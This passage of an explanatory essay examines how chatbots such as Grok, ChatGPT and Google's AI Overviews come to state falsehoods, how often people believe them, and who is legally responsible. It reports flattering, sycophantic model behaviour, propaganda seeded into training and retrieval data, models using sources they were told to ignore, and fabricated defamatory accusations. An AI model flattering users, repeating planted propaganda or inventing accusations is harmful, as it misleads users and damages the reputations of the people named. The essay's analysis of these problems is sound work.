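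The July episode is some evidence against Musk's argument that fewer restrictions make a chatbot more truthful, because xAI itself identified an instruction to disregard political correctness as one of the harmful lines. The evidence is limited because the lines about tone and engagement also contributed, and much of what Grok posted was hateful opinion rather than factual error.

Instructions also have limited control over a chatbot's answers. The Decoder describes New York Times tests in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially on government and the economy, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Earlier that year, xAI had removed an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. Grok's answers about them remained softer afterwards, so The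 Decoder suspected that xAI had also changed the model in other ways.

In both episodes, the problem was an instruction that somebody at xAI had added. xAI lacked constraints on itself, such as a second person to approve prompt changes and a test of the new version before millions of people could see its replies. That describes the problem more accurately than "released without ethical constraints."

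### Agreeing with the user

The July instruction to match the tone of a post was in effect an instruction to be sycophantic. OpenAI produced a similar problem through training. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began rolling back the update three days later.

OpenAI said in early May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

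This case supports the charge better than most of the evidence does. Researchers already knew that human raters favour agreeable answers, yet OpenAI released a model without testing whether it was too agreeable. The harm was mostly bad advice and flattery, though, and nobody knows how many false factual statements the update caused. Agreeing with a user leads a chatbot to state a falsehood only if the user believes or suggests one. This happens often enough to matter, as the Bondi Beach exchanges and NewsGuard's leading prompts illustrate.

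### The Pravda network and data voids

Some falsehoods begin outside the company that makes the chatbot. A chatbot that repeats an untrue article may have followed its instructions perfectly. The question is then whether the company could have kept the article out of the material the chatbot draws on.

The most debated example is the Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read them. The nonprofit concluded that the network's main aim was probably to get its claims into AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses (summarized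 in Meduza, 2025).

Other researchers got a much lower figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in Harvard's Misinformation Review, found that only 5% of chatbots' answers repeated Russian disinformation. Another 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, but most of these answers flagged the sites as unverified or disputed. The researchers attribute the failures to data voids, where chatbots cite Pravda because few other sites have written about a subject. On this view, the number of articles Pravda publishes on well-covered subjects makes little difference.

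The choice of questions, including NewsGuard's use of leading and malign prompts, probably accounts for much of the gap between 33% and 5%. A researcher quoted in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) asked four chatbots neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About one in five responses cited Russian state media, and the share rose as the questions became more loaded.

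Even an alarming number of citations to propaganda doesn't show that chatbots state falsehoods. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that major chatbots usually cited propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries when asked about international conflicts. That category is broad, and a chatbot can cite such a source in order to reject it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources chatbots cited were highly credible. It counted about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots and AI summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them, according to Huo.

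The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes on every subject will fill data voids whether or not it has identified them. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six repeated the false claim as fact, The Decoder reported. Few reliable outlets are likely to have written about the invented insult before fact-checkers noticed it.

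### Whether propaganda has reached the training data

A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a website by blocking the address. If the site's text was in the model's training data, removing its influence is much harder and may require retraining the model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, therefore examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

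That is a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion pages with each release, although it could still matter on subjects that few other sites cover. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these articles, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1, predates most of them. Instead, DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda, giving it the opening of an article to see whether it could complete the rest.

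The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But the model could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, never entered the archive in readable form because they load their text with code that Common Crawl's software does not run.

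DFRLab concludes that training data has "already been compromised" and expects the Pravda articles to skew future models. The first claim is fair in that Llama had learned at least one piece of propaganda. But a model that can complete an article from its opening sentence won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them. The Doppelgänger result suggests that a developer's filtering can keep propaganda out of the training data, or that models retain little of most propaganda they are trained on.

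Some developers have begun to filter their training data deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers excluded the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions, and knew of nobody who had done this before. If they were right, most companies had omitted an available constraint, which gives some support to the charge that missing constraints cause falsehoods. But blocking is never complete. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

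### When reliable pages are scarce

If data voids are the main problem, blocking bad sources solves only part of it, because the chatbot still lacks good ones. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher who commented on NPR's test, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false narrative than in those where it succeeded.

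*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes an audit of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether the claim was true in 16%. When at least one certified fact-checking organization had debunked the story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% when none had.

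So a fact-checker may be able to reduce a chatbot's errors without the company doing anything. The researchers also found that models used the particular vocabulary of corrections published in time for their training, which suggests the models learned from them. But the 17-point gap may overstate the effect, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other people will also have written about.

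Data voids are especially common in small languages. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined questions about a contested referendum in Iceland and found few or no trustworthy pages in Icelandic for many of them. A company could limit its chatbot to approved sources, but it would then answer fewer questions.

Models can use a source even when told to ignore it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source and told them to disregard the unreliable one when writing a summary. When the sources were The New York Times and the discussion site Reddit, another AI model classified 79% of GPT-4o's summaries as influenced by Reddit, and 87% of those by o3, a later OpenAI model. An instruction to use only trustworthy sources is an ethical constraint, so these models had one but often failed to follow it. Removing the unreliable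 page before the model sees it would be safer, but software or people would first have to recognize it as unreliable.

### Governments and the text models learn from

A constraint can itself produce falsehoods if it is meant to protect an official position. Chinese chatbots are the usual example. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position on the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. That finding and NewsGuard's audit of Chinese chatbots suggest that these chatbots are less accurate on topics where Beijing has an interest.

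Such audits cannot show whether a chatbot's answers result from its company's instructions or from its training data. The study in *Nature* that found ChatGPT more favourable to China in Chinese than in English points to the training data, and Huo notes that the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its newspapers may therefore influence foreign chatbots without contacting their makers or setting up a network like Pravda.

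The effect is on how favourable the answers are, which is different from how many are false. For example, "It depends on how you define democracy" is evasive but not false. A company could reduce the bias with constraints such as giving less weight to state media in its training data or checking that answers agree across languages.

### Which falsehoods a constraint would prevent

Constraints are most effective against falsehoods that users deliberately request. If Le Chat had refused as often as GPT-5.2 did, NewsGuard would probably not have obtained its fake news story about an American F-15. But constraints work only if people use a constrained model. Hackenburg and colleagues used their persuasion training to make a small open model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o's August 2024 version, so a determined propagandist could do without the large companies' products. Stronger guardrails in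 ChatGPT and its rivals would stop casual misuse and make other misuse less convenient.

Companies can also prevent the falsehoods that their own instructions and training introduce. Grok would not have inserted "white genocide" into answers about baseball if xAI had required approval for changes to its prompt. A test for sycophancy could have delayed OpenAI's update. The companies are most clearly at fault in these cases, because the remedy was easy and within their control.

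When a chatbot's source is wrong, a constraint helps only if something marks the source as doubtful. Blocking known propaganda sites would not have caught the hoax article about Edward Crabtree, and a rule against relying on new websites would sometimes delay true news. In a data void, where little or no reliable information is available, the most a constraint can do is make the chatbot say that it found nothing reliable.

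A truth constraint is least effective against falsehoods that come from missing knowledge. Models tend to guess when they lack a fact, and telling a model to be accurate does not give it the boundaries of congressional districts in Wyoming. The instruction can make the model look them up or decline to answer, but only if the model can detect that the information is missing. A rule that every claim must be true also would not stop a chatbot from presenting accurate facts in a way that supports a false conclusion.

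## Whether people believe chatbots and pass on what they say

Chatbots' responsibility for the spread of falsehoods also depends on whether people see, believe and repeat their errors. Surveys show roughly how many people get news from chatbots, and experiments have measured how a conversation with one affects people's beliefs. Much less is known about what people do with an answer afterwards.

### How many people get news from chatbots

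The annual Digital News Report has the broadest figures. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call it their main source. In the same survey, 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news organizations' websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Chatbot use grew mostly in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that it was not rising in the UK or the US.

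These are shares of people, not of reading. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question a week and reads thirty articles on news websites counts as a user of both. Chatbots' share of all news reading is therefore probably well below 10%. More than a billion people use chatbots, but most of that use evidently has little to do with news.

Using chatbots for news is more common among the young (17% of the youngest age group, compared with 5% of the oldest), people who are extremely interested in news (19%), and those on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). These users see plenty of other news, so they have more chances to notice a mistake, but they may also be more likely than most to repeat what they read.

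Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of chatbot users. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, so fewer than half of the users did this regularly. A third of users ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable. A wrong answer to that question could matter more than other errors, because it would affect how the user reads everything else from that source.

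People ask chatbots political questions about more than elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations with AI. Many of the conversations concerned public services, taxes or the courts. A wrong answer about a tax form can harm the person who relies on it, but that person has little reason to pass it on.

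### Chatbots and web search around the 2024 British election

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied both use and belief. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Just after the July 2024 general election, they surveyed 2,499 British adults eligible to vote.

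Of the chatbot users, 32% (equivalent to 13% of eligible voters) had used one in the previous four weeks to look up politics or current affairs. The researchers describe this as information relevant to people's electoral choice, but the survey option covered any British political issue, so the share who asked about the election itself was probably smaller. When asked to pick their sources of political information from a list, only 9% of people picked chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate. This measures confidence more than accuracy, since people who believed a false answer would also have called it accurate.

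The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 1,147 other people. Participants rated how much they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and the rest with a search engine, and rated the statements again.

Both groups ended up slightly better informed. Their agreement with true statements rose and their agreement with false ones fell, by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The chatbot users did about as well as the others and took about 18 minutes instead of 20.

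This is the comparison that Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument needed, and the result favours them.

The trial does not quite establish that the two methods are equal, though. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, and it would have to fit inside the negligible range to demonstrate equivalence. Researching a subject had an overall effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could still be somewhat worse or somewhat better than search.

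In a further study of 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed people's beliefs in true and false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did. GPT-4o did change beliefs when Costello and colleagues had it promote conspiracy theories, but in that study it could invent evidence and spent each conversation on one theory. The British participants, by contrast, were researching broad subjects.

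Reliable material on the British topics is also plentiful, so the trial provides little evidence about data voids or the first hours after an attack such as the one at Bondi Beach. It left out models known for a strong political slant and the newer chatbots that search the web. It also didn't test practical questions, such as when to register to vote.

The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That conclusion is fair for ordinary questions on well-documented subjects.

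### What makes people give up a false belief

Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs. The research on this began with a 2024 paper in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an AI model answered their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are unusually large effects for a correction, and the effect was still there two months later.

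It was not clear why this worked. People might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, liked its patience, or given in to the length of its answers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing features of the conversation one at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and 1,290 Americans, whose average confidence in their chosen theory was 82 out of 100.

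| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. In that version, the model's replies still called the theory false but relied on analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

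The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and by 1.4 after a conversation with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated one.

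The evidence seems to account for most of the effect. The other features may still contribute, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail, so it is unclear which mattered most.

This finding partly weakens and partly supports the charge against the companies. A chatbot that supplies good evidence can correct beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. But people usually cannot check the evidence during the conversation, and the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed that invented evidence can persuade them too. In the first of those experiments, Costello and colleagues found that debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points,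 while promotion moved only 7% that far. Debunking also did more to change what people said they would post. Yet participants' trust in AI rose more after a conversation that had misled them than after one that had corrected them.

Low trust in chatbots may protect people less than the Reuters Institute's figures suggest. In the three experiments pooled in *Just the Facts*, people with low trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than a comparison group did. If distrust does so little to weaken the effect of accurate evidence, it may not do much against false evidence either, though these experiments didn't test that.

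The researchers also arranged these conversations, recruiting people, asking them about a theory and having a model argue with them. Outside an experiment, a believer has to want to hear the other side, or at least ask a question that invites it. The results show what a chatbot can do to a false belief, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Short fact-checks have had more mixed results than long, tailored arguments. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that fact-checks from a popular language model could make people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones. But *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, describes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, about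 as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so researchers cannot see whether people pass the answers on. Grok's public replies on X are an exception. Indicator reports that "is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on the platform. Fact-checking accounts for between 8% and 22% of requests, depending on the study.

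Few people see a typical Grok reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply appeared on 44 screens and received no likes, reposts or replies. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled exchanges from later that year and found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days.

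Replies can get many views in total even if the median reply gets few. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in one week of August 2025, and Grok answered about 62% of such requests. If half of those answers had more than 20 views each, that half had at least 44 million views in total. Most of the answers had nothing to do with fact-checking, and many must have been accurate. But the total is too large to dismiss just because few people see the typical reply, and the median doesn't show how many people saw the few replies that spread widely.

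Grok's accuracy is hard to judge because fact-checkers often disagree with one another. In a later version of the research by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*. Grok therefore disagreed with the professionals about as often as they disagreed among themselves, on posts that were evidently difficult to judge, so its mismatches were not necessarily errors. Grok can do worse when news is moving fast. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its trouble with posts about that conflict.

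A chatbot can give its user a false belief by calling a true post false as well as by calling a false post true. An audit that tests only false claims cannot detect the first kind of error. Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that, where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. If those verdicts are roughly right, people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting a true one as a false one. Perplexity's model checked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with about four in five. Only 30% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source, so most users had little to check the verdict against.

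Some people who tag Grok want support for what they already believe. Mei and colleagues distinguish its role as an "advocate", which a user enlists in a dispute, from its role as a "truth arbiter", which settles a question between users. Bobek and colleagues found that people who used Grok more than once were nearly twice as likely to bring it into a debate as people who used it once (18.6% of requests against 10.3%). The X user who already believed in Edward Crabtree fits this pattern. In such cases a false answer gives the believer something to show other people, even if it doesn't create the belief.

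None of these studies tracked the chatbot's answer beyond the thread, so they did not count how many people took a screenshot of it, repeated it in their own words or told a friend. Wack and Warren also did not observe whether the person who asked accepted the verdict. People posted large numbers of ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow in 2022, which shows that they will paste chatbot text in bulk when a site rewards them for answering, but we can infer little from this about how they treat a claim in the news.

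Grok might also affect the spread of falsehoods by displacing other corrections. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly once enough raters with differing views find it helpful. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project activity in the system without it. In the three months after Grok arrived, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection.

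If Grok caused that fall, it replaced some notes with less visible answers. A published note appears under the original post, where every reader can see it, while Grok's answer is somewhere in the replies. But Grok is much faster. In Wack and Warren's data, it typically answered within a minute, while notes, when they appeared, usually came more than seven hours after the first request to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about had a visible note. It is uncertain whether Grok caused the fall, because three months is a short period on which to base a projection. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note.

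### Propaganda written with AI

Propagandists spread a chatbot's text deliberately, whether or not they believe it. The question is whether AI helps them reach more readers or only produce more text.

*Generative Propaganda*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 by the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack and three colleagues, examined a state-backed propaganda site before and after it adopted AI writing. (It is separate from the study of influencers and consultants with the same main title.) This approach has an advantage over laboratory experiments because the propagandists chose the tool and the topics themselves. But to learn whether AI made the operation more influential, one would need to know not only what the site published but also how many people read the articles and what they believed afterwards.

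AI companies have some evidence on reach because they investigate accounts that misuse their products. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI compared the engagement that posts received and concluded that AI-generated content on its own did not appear to have been decisive, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it mattered more. In a scam described in the same report, targeted advertising seems to have brought in the victims. Both findings support Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that distribution is the bottleneck.

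OpenAI also grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread beyond where it started. It placed a group of accounts posting about technology and tariffs in Category One because it found activity on only one platform and no evidence that the campaign had spread further. The Iranian operation reported in October 2026 did spread further, since some legitimate outlets published its invented stories.

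Such groups want chatbots for more than writing posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several platforms, and used it to polish their internal work reports. They also invented personas, including Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer to criticize the United States. This tactic avoids the bottleneck of building an audience, because an influencer already has one.

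The campaigns have continued through the year. OpenAI reports that it banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026) and a Russian group promoting a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Guardrails blocked only some of the requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But ChatGPT did edit the same user's status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

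These accounts of limited reach deserve some caution. OpenAI can investigate only the operations that it detects and that use its products, and these may not include the most skilful ones. A propagandist running an open model on their own computers leaves no trace with any company. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its products did not make propaganda more effective. Still, the conclusion fits what Kapoor and Narayanan found independently about election deepfakes.

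### The missing measurement

No study has measured what share of the false claims in circulation began with a chatbot. Audits count a chatbot's errors, and the experiments measure what people believe after talking to one. Researchers cannot use either method to estimate how many of the false claims people encounter in a normal week would be absent without chatbots.

To measure how much chatbots contribute to the spread of falsehoods, a study would have to start from the falsehoods. Researchers would draw a random sample of posts and articles, weighted by views, from several platforms, and fact-checkers would pick out the false claims. The researchers would then look for each claim's earliest public appearance. AI companies would search their own logs for conversations in which a chatbot had stated the claim before that date, and report the result without handing over the conversations. This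 would separate the claims that a chatbot invented from those it repeated, such as the Crabtree story.

Tracing origins would not show whether chatbots had changed what people believe. To test that, a company could give a random group of consenting users a version with a stricter constraint, such as one that declines to answer more often, for several months. Researchers would then survey these users and users of the standard version about their beliefs, and compare what the two groups posted. OpenAI, for example, had users try its sycophantic update before release and could have asked them factual questions.

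The tracing study would probably miss much of what people pass on, because they reword what they read and repeat it in private messages and conversation. Open models also leave no central logs to search. The study's figure would therefore be a minimum, and producing it would require the cooperation of companies that might not welcome the findings.

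## Who is responsible for a chatbot's falsehood

A study that traced a false claim back to a chatbot would establish causal responsibility, because people would not have encountered the claim without the chatbot. It would not settle moral responsibility (who deserves blame) or legal responsibility (whom a court can order to pay or to stop). Someone who shares a convincing forgery helps cause harm without deserving much blame, and a German court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding the company at fault.

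Blame depends mainly on how much control people had and what they could foresee. Benefit matters too, because it seems fair that those who profit from a risk should pay when it goes wrong. At least five parties can have a hand in a chatbot's falsehood:

| Party | Control | Foresight | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the original lie | Could have left it unwritten | Knows it is false and wants people to believe it | Whatever the lie was meant to achieve |
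| Website that carries it | Can reject or remove it | Anything from full knowledge to none | Readers and perhaps advertising |
| Developer of the model | Chooses the training data, post-training and guardrails | Knows there will be errors, but rarely which ones | Income from the model |
| Company that deploys the chatbot | Chooses its instructions, its sources and whether to offer it at all | The same, plus whatever users complain about | Customers, or lower staff costs |
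| User who repeats the answer | Can check it or keep quiet | Often very little | Usually small |

Google both develops and deploys its search summaries, whereas an airline with a chatbot on its website may not have helped train the model.

### An invented accusation and a piece of propaganda

Late in 2024, customers began cancelling their contracts with Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports the company's allegation that Google's AI Overviews made up the lawsuit and cited several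 web pages that did not mention it.

If that is correct, no person made up the accusation and no website carried it. The customers had little reason to doubt an answer that came with citations. Google built the system, decided to put its answers at the top of the page, and could have checked this answer against the pages it cited. It could not have foreseen this sentence, but it knew that some summaries would be wrong. Google therefore has nearly all the responsibility, although how much blame it deserves depends on how hard it had tried to prevent such errors and how quickly it corrected this one.

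The false story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep" is different, because somebody invented the insult on purpose. That person had full control and knew the story was untrue, so they deserve most of the blame, along with any site that knowingly published it. The companies whose chatbots repeated the story share a smaller part of the blame, because the error was probably avoidable (some chatbots in NewsGuard's test did not repeat it) and researchers had by then been warning for months about propaganda aimed at chatbots.

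The propagandist's guilt does not excuse the companies' carelessness, because blaming one party does not reduce the blame on another. The same goes for users. Someone who asks in good faith and passes on the answer has done little wrong, but the X user who named Crabtree before consulting Grok had already chosen to spread an unchecked claim.

### Whether an unpredictable system leaves nobody responsible

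In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control it, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so there may be nobody to blame. Language models seem to fit this description. No engineer wrote the sentence about Wolf River, and nobody at Google could have known it would appear.

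The usual reply is that although nobody chose the individual sentence, the company chose to release a system that would publish millions of sentences no person had read first. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though they couldn't predict which one. Similarly, a company can measure before release how often its model is wrong, and then decide whether to delay it, keep it off certain subjects or check its answers.

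This reply shows that somebody is responsible, but not that releasing the system was wrong. Carmakers know that some of their cars will be in fatal crashes, and people blame them only for defects they could reasonably have avoided. A company that tested its chatbot properly and corrected errors promptly might owe compensation for a falsehood without deserving blame for it. The reply is also weaker for open models, because the developer chooses to release the model but loses control of it once others download it.

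### What an American public figure has to prove

The gap that Matthias described is a practical problem in American defamation law. A public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, but there may be no such person if a model wrote the statement.

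This was one of the obstacles in Walters v. OpenAI. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. The journalist admitted he had not believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

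A Georgia court dismissed Walters's case in May 2025. It held that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. It also held that Walters could not prove actual malice (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him*, 2025). Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

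In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. If other courts agree, companies have a legal reason to adopt constraints, though perhaps not to make them effective. Goldman also warns that comparing a company with industry standards leads to expensive arguments about how to define the industry and its standards.

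### When somebody has told the company

A complaint can make it easier to hold a company responsible, because afterwards at least one person there knows about the falsehood. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck relies on this in his suit against Google. He had sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled in August without a ruling, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on bias in AI.

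Starbuck sued Google that October over 22 statements, including claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

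On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage, she had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win, so her ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

Starbuck first complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The statements in the lawsuit date from 14 August onwards. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped the falsehoods but did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice, but she had not seen the letters, so this is only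 a possibility.

Even with a detailed letter, Google could not have predicted the chatbot's next false accusation against Starbuck, because the accusations changed from day to day. But Google could have made the chatbot decline questions about his supposed crimes until it had fixed the problem. A company has a harder time arguing that its model was unpredictable when the complaint is specific and the remedy is simple.

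Starbuck also cites the chatbot's own output as evidence of malice. He alleges that it generated statements that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics the company's executives disliked, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026) discusses this in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* as a case of a chatbot informing on its maker. Adams called the theory "sensational" but allowed it for now because she could not rule out that the system understood its own design. The output is very weak evidence, since a chatbot that invents criminal records can also invent a confession. Google's own records would be a much better guide to what its staff intended and how many people saw the false statements.

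James Keene, an author who says he worked for the FBI, makes a similar argument in Illinois. He alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving life in prison for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that new false statements about him were still appearing in September 2026. That month a federal judge allowed part of his case to proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint in October, and he too must prove actual malice.

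Wolf River has an easier task because it is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of lost business. One customer ended a $150,000 contract after reading the false claim, and the company puts its total losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. For these reasons, The Volokh Conspiracy considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones. In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline, which has no bearing on who is right.

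Such suits are still rare. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who keeps a list in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, had counted nine in American courts by mid-2026. No court has awarded damages in the American cases described here.

### A company that puts a chatbot on its website

Customers may not need to prove actual malice or harm to their reputation if a company's chatbot misinforms them about the company's services. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

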